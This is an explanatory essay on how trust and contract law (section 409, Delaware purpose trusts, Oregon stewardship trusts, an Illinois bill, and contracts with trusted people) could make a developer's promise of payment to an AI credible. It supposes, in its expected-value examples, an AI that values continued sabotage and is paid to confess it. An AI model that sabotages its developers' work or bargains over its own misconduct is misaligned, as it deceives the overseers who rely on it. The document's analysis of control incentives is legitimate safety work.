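The official comment in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes confirms that the settlor can choose who receives a surplus. The developer could therefore name a malaria charity to receive any surplus if a court reduced the trust, so that the money would not go to the developer or its creditors.

The charity would then have a reason to ask for a cut, as Princeton did in *Lyon Estate*. This matters less if the AI chose the charity. Suppose the AI values a dollar given to the charity at a fraction a of a dollar spent on its main purpose. With the symbols from the earlier calculation, the offer is worth

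p × [(1 − q)V + q(C + a(V − C))]

The earlier example had an 80% chance of payment and a 50% chance that a court would cut $10 million to $50,000. If a is one half, the offer is worth about $6.01 million, compared with $4.02 million when the AI gets nothing from the surplus. An AI that valued continued sabotage at $5 million would now accept, as long as it valued a dollar for the charity at least about a quarter as much as a dollar of its own.

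The wording should cover any surplus, whenever a court finds it, to avoid a dispute like the one Nora's brother Paul had with the shelter over the trust for her dog, Biscuit. The document should also name substitutes, because the default rule could return the money to the developer if every named recipient has closed. A foundation that the developer controls would be a poor choice of recipient.

### Penalising people who ask for a cut

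A no-contest clause takes a gift away from anyone who challenges a will or trust. Suppose Nora also left Paul $20,000, which he would lose if he asked a court to reduce Biscuit's trust. If winning would bring him the whole $39,995 surplus, then ignoring legal costs, he would expect to gain by asking only if he thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

Some courts would not enforce the penalty. Under the Uniform Probate Code, such a clause in a will is unenforceable against someone who had probable cause to sue, and Florida does not enforce these clauses at all. Paul could argue that he has probable cause because a statute lets courts release a surplus.

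The clause has even less effect on a developer. Paul could lose his $20,000 gift, but a developer that receives nothing under the trust has nothing to forfeit. Its right to the surplus comes from the statute, and it could ask for $9.95 million at the cost of its lawyers' fees.

A developer could give the clause some force by leaving a deposit with an independent party, who would give it to the AI's chosen charity if the developer asked a court to reduce the trust. If the developer thought it had a 50% chance of recovering $9.95 million, the deposit would have to be about $5 million to deter it, so naming another recipient for the surplus is cheaper.

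A penalty worded too broadly could also harm the AI. The penalty should apply to requests to reduce the fund, but not to complaints that the trustee is misusing it.

### Paying in instalments

A court cannot release money that the trustee has already spent. The developer could therefore fund a $10 million trust in ten annual payments of $1 million, starting on signing, instead of all at once. If the trustee spent each payment promptly, the trust would rarely hold enough to be worth a lawsuit.

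The AI would then have to trust the developer to keep paying. The table shows the expected total for different chances that payments stop for good before each new instalment. It assumes a court never cuts the instalments and leaves out interest.

| Arrangement | Expected total |
|---|---|
| **Instalments, 5% yearly chance that they stop** | $8.03 million |
| **Instalments, 10% yearly chance** | $6.51 million |
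| **Instalments, 20% yearly chance** | $4.46 million |
| **All at once, 50% chance of a cut to $50,000** | $5.03 million |

Instalments are better for the AI here unless the chance that they stop in a given year is above about 17%. The developer's incentive to stop paying is strongest soon after the AI confesses, when the developer still owes most of the money.

Spending the money soon also conflicts with Stastny and colleagues' plan to hold most of it until society is stable. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* also opposes giving AIs control over large resources before then, but it supports setting a precedent now with small, harmless payments, such as a $100 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation at Claude's request.

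Instalments suit donations like that one. Money held back for decades needs another form of protection, whether it is already in one trust or is added gradually.

### Delaware's purpose trusts

The most direct way to avoid the excess-funds clause is to choose a law without it, such as Section 3556 of Delaware's code. This section allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". The trustee can apply the property only to its intended use, with no exception for a surplus. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, approved on August 21, 2025, made the law more detailed.

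Delaware's pet-trust statute has no excess-funds clause. It defines an animal as a nonhuman member of the animal kingdom and excludes "inanimate objects", so a trust for an AI would have to use section 3556.

A Delaware trust can also last much longer than the 21 years in section 409's model text. The Delaware Code's *Rule against perpetuities* sets no time limit on cash, shares or other personal property held in trust, and specifically rules out the common-law limit on purpose trusts. Land is subject to a 110-year rule. A developer could therefore fund an AI's trust with cash and let it run until the people judging the AI reach a decision.

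The *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a note from the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, lists existing uses of these trusts, including looking after car collections, maintaining cryogenically preserved people and promoting non-charitable causes. None involves paying an AI, but the list shows how broadly lawyers read "purpose".

The 2025 act also fills a gap in section 409 by specifying who can ask for an enforcer. Anyone whose interest in the trust's purpose goes beyond that of the general public can ask the Court of Chancery, which handles trust cases, to appoint or remove an enforcer. A charity that the AI had chosen might qualify. Receiving a donation would not by itself make the charity a beneficiary, so it could not demand accounts or sue on that basis.

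The trust document can override the rule on who may ask a court to reduce the funding. It can also give one person "exclusive standing" to enforce the trust. That would help an AI if the person were independent, but a developer could give the role to its own lawyer and prevent anyone else from enforcing the trust.

### What can still go wrong in Delaware

Delaware courts can still redirect a purpose trust's money in limited circumstances. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), if the purpose becomes unconstitutional or the trust no longer serves any purpose, the Court of Chancery must use the money in a way that fits the settlor's purposes rather than return it to the settlor.

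This rule could protect an AI whose developer deletes its weights. By default, Section 409 would give the developer back the money set aside to run the model. A Delaware judge could instead give it to a cause the AI had supported, if that fitted the trust's purposes. But the trust document can replace the Delaware rule too, so an AI would need to check that the document does not return the money to the developer.

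The larger danger is that the parties to the trust can change it without a judge. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), the settlor, all current fiduciaries and all beneficiaries can together rewrite an irrevocable trust by written consent, even if the change defeats a material purpose of the trust.

A purpose trust may have no beneficiaries who could refuse consent, so the 2025 act requires the consent of each serving enforcer instead. For an AI's trust, the developer, the trustee and the enforcer could therefore agree to return $9.95 million to the developer. If the enforcer had resigned and had not been replaced, the act's wording suggests that the developer and the trustee could do this alone.

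An honest enforcer can block the change. Fiduciaries have no duty to consent, and they are not liable for refusing unless they commit wilful misconduct. A trust document can also rule out these agreements, but it must do so expressly.

If the company storing the AI's weights closed, the trustee might need to change the trust's terms quickly, and a complete ban on changes by agreement would make that harder. The developer could try a narrower ban that protects the amount, the purpose and the choice of who receives any leftover money, but allows administrative details to be changed by agreement. Delaware's statute does not specify whether a partial ban works, so a full ban with detailed instructions for replacing suppliers is safer.

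A developer does not have to be based in Delaware to use Delaware trust law. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a settlor can generally choose which state's law governs the trust, unless that choice conflicts with a strong public policy of the state most closely connected to the issue. An Oregon food company, for example, has already used a Delaware purpose trust.

### Oregon's stewardship trusts

A group of small farmers and activists started Organically Grown Company near Eugene, Oregon, in the 1970s. By the time its founders were thinking about retirement, it had 200 employees and distributed organic produce across several states. The founders wanted to take out some of the money they had earned without leaving the company to a buyer who didn't care about its environmental mission.

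The founders decided to put the company in a purpose trust. In *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, the law professor Susan Gary recounts that their lawyers advised against Oregon's version of section 409 and recommended Delaware, which had removed the restrictions that troubled them. In April 2018, the company signed a trust agreement with the Northern Trust Company of Delaware.

The restrictions in section 409's model text suit a business poorly. They limit enforcement to 21 years, which is too short for a company meant to last for generations. If the company grew, a court might also decide that it was worth more than its mission required and distribute part of it as surplus. Gary points out that sections 408 and 409 came from cases about honorary trusts, none of which held a business, and that the drafters presumably did not have businesses in mind.

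Oregon's 2019 law, which Gary helped draft, created a separate "stewardship trust" for holding a business's assets. Gary thought Delaware's statute gave only basic authorisation and left lawyers to invent everything else. Oregon's law sets out the roles of the people involved, and much of it is default rules that a company can change in its trust agreement.

The law's history suggests that its drafters wanted to avoid section 409's restrictions. Before relying on the law, a developer's lawyer should confirm in the statute that a court cannot release a surplus and that no time limit applies.

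An AI's trust might not qualify anyway, because it would need a business purpose. A fund of $10 million in cash, set aside to pay for a confession, is not a business. A trust that held shares in the developer would come closest, such as one holding the 10% of a company's equity that one proposal would set aside for AIs. But even for that trust, paying an AI for past cooperation may not count as a business purpose.

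### The Illinois bill

*HB4436*, a broader bill considered by the Illinois General Assembly, would create a "virtuous trust" for "a business or other noncharitable purpose", which seems wide enough to include paying an AI. Under the bill, "No court shall have authority to determine" that the fund exceeds the amount required for its intended use, so courts could not cut it as excessive. The bill would also exempt these trusts from the common-law rule against perpetuities, and it sets no fixed term.

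The bill is not law. According to the legislative tracker PRIA (2026), the House passed it 108 to 0 on April 14, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Assignments Committee. LegiList's *HB 4436* (2026) lists the latest action as April 28, in the Senate.

Earlier versions stalled at the same stage. LegiScan's *IL HB4594* (2024) records that the House passed one in April 2024, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4594* (2024) shows that it returned to the Assignments Committee that June. A Senate version, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025), went back to the committee in April 2025. A developer in Illinois still has only the state's ordinary purpose trust, which ends after 21 years.

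| Law | Can a court release a surplus? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 409, model text** | Yes | No enforcement after 21 years |
| **Delaware, section 3556** | The section gives no such power | None for cash or shares; 110-year rule for land |
| **Illinois bill, not enacted** | No, the bill forbids it | None |

If Illinois passed the bill, the AI would still depend on the people the developer appointed. Each virtuous trust would have a purpose committee of at least three people, separate from the trustee and the enforcers. By default, the committee could tell the trustee how to distribute the money and remove an enforcer without giving a reason. The committee and the enforcers could end the trust if they all agreed.

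Suppose a developer filled the committee with its own staff and let them choose any new enforcer. If the first enforcer objected to ending the trust, the staff could appoint a more agreeable replacement. A developer that wanted an AI to believe its promise would have to remove these powers in the trust document. If the trust ends and the document doesn't fully dispose of the money, the bill provides some protection by having a court decide where the money goes, in keeping with the trust's purposes.

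The national model laws are unlikely to change soon. The Uniform Law Commission's February announcement, *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026), includes no project on section 408 or 409. One committee will draft a law on who keeps the pets after a divorce. Another will study restrictions on charitable gifts and may lead to changes in the Trust Code, but a trust that pays an AI is usually not charitable.

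### Paying a person to look after a pet

Before the statutes existed, owners could provide for pets by making a person the beneficiary. Charles Rounds, a law professor at Suffolk University, describes one version of this method in *Trusts for pets*. The trust pays a caretaker a fixed annual sum for as long as the pet lives, provided the caretaker looks after it properly. An independent trustee owns the pet, covers its reasonable costs and can stop the payments if the caretaker neglects it.

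Suppose Nora had used this method for Biscuit and promised her neighbour Elena $5,000 a year. Elena could sue if the bank stopped paying her, because she would be an ordinary beneficiary. The people next in line for the money could also go to court if the bank kept paying Elena after she neglected Biscuit. To satisfy the common-law rule against perpetuities, the trust would end 20 years after the last survivor in a group of people alive at Nora's death had died.

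The excess-funds clause in section 408 would not apply, because the trust would not depend on that section, so no judge would ask whether Elena needed $5,000 a year. Rounds also objects that section 408 puts the people who would receive the leftover money in direct conflict with the pet. His own method does not fully avoid this conflict, since the people next in line after Elena would get the money sooner if Biscuit died, but they at least have a financial reason to report neglect.

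A developer could adapt the method by paying Elena to carry out an AI's wishes. Suppose the trust gives her $50,000 a year as long as she spends another $500,000 of its money on the computing or donations the AI requests. An independent trustee would check the receipts before paying her.

This arrangement protects Elena's $50,000 better than the AI's $500,000. If the trustee refused to release the larger sum, Elena could sue, but the trustee might settle by paying her salary and keeping the rest for the next human beneficiaries. A judge might also notice that most of the money was for the AI and treat that part as a purpose trust, so section 409 and its excess-funds clause would apply again.

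Under Delaware's 2025 act, a person who receives money only at the trustee's discretion cannot force the trustee to pay. The trust document would therefore have to require payment once Elena met the conditions.

### Contracts with people the AI trusts

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme, developed by Nardo and Weil in 2025, that uses contracts instead of a trust. The developer signs separate contracts with several people, promising to pay them if the AI behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably. In return, each person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer.

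Each person then promises the AI that they will spend the money as it asks. They also promise to sue if the developer refuses to pay, and to spend any settlement in the same way. The AI cannot enforce these promises, so it would suggest people it trusts to keep them. The proposal lists sixteen candidates, mostly American, and recommends adding people from other countries.

The excess-funds clause does not apply to a contract debt. If a developer owes someone $10 million under a valid contract, a judge does not consider how much of it the person needs. Using a contract also means that nobody has to persuade a court to enforce a trust for an AI, because all the parties are legal persons.

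One commenter thought courts would come to treat the arrangement as a form of legal representation, which would imply that the AI was a legal person. That seems unlikely to affect payment, because a court could order the developer to pay the person it owes without deciding whether that person had promised the money to anyone else.

Relying on several people reduces the chance that the AI gets nothing. Suppose each person is 80% likely to keep the promise, independently of the others. The AI should expect $8 million from a $10 million promise whether it relies on one person or ten. But the chance of getting nothing falls from 20% with one person to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This would appeal to a risk-averse AI like the one in Forethought's example.

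The calculation fails if everyone lets the AI down for the same reason. If the developer went bankrupt before paying, for example, the people would have to claim alongside its other creditors. A trust the developer had already funded would be safer. The people might also owe income tax on the payments. At the top federal rate of 37%, the developer would have to pay up to about $15.9 million to leave $10 million for the AI, before any state tax or deductions.

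Two parties to a contract can also agree to change it. A developer could offer someone $1 million to give up a $10 million claim, and the only obstacle would be that person's promise to the AI. Once the person received the money, it could pass to their creditors or, if they died, to their heirs.

### What the AI would have to trust

| Arrangement | People the AI relies on | What it needs from the courts | If the developer goes bankrupt |
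|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 409 trust** | Trustee and enforcer | To enforce a trust for an AI and leave the fund intact | Money is set aside, but creditors may seek a surplus |
| **Delaware purpose trust** | Trustee and enforcer | To enforce a trust for an AI | Money is set aside |
| **Trust with a paid caretaker** | Trustee and caretaker | To treat the caretaker as an ordinary beneficiary | Money is set aside |
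| **Contracts with trusted people** | The people who receive the money | To enforce an ordinary contract | People must claim with other creditors |

The proposal's author places these ideas on a scale, with the legal rights for AIs that Salib and Goldstein suggest at one end, Stastny and colleagues' foundation in the middle, and the contracts at the other end. The contracts suit an AI that doubts courts would decide a new kind of case in its favour but trusts certain people to keep their word. The author now believes that most of the credibility comes from those people rather than from any legal mechanism, and suggests using whichever scheme the AIs find most convincing.

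These people may also have to judge when paying is safe. One commenter liked leaving that decision to them, but thought that only three to five of the sixteen could do the whole job. Someone the AI trusts to pay might be too easily persuaded, and someone the developer trusts to wait might never pay.

Every arrangement also requires the AI to believe that the documents are real. The author admits having no clever solution. A developer that tightly controls what a model sees could fake an email from a trusted researcher. Faking a live video call would be harder, especially if the model could browse the internet freely, but that freedom would make the model harder to monitor.

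A developer could combine the contracts with the safety of a funded trust by naming the trusted people as its ordinary beneficiaries. The trustee would hold $10 million for them, and each would promise the AI to spend their share as it wished. Section 409 would not apply, and the developer's later bankruptcy would not normally affect the money. But the developer and all the beneficiaries could agree to end the trust under section 411, so if the developer offered to split the fund with the beneficiaries, the AI would need at least one of them to refuse.
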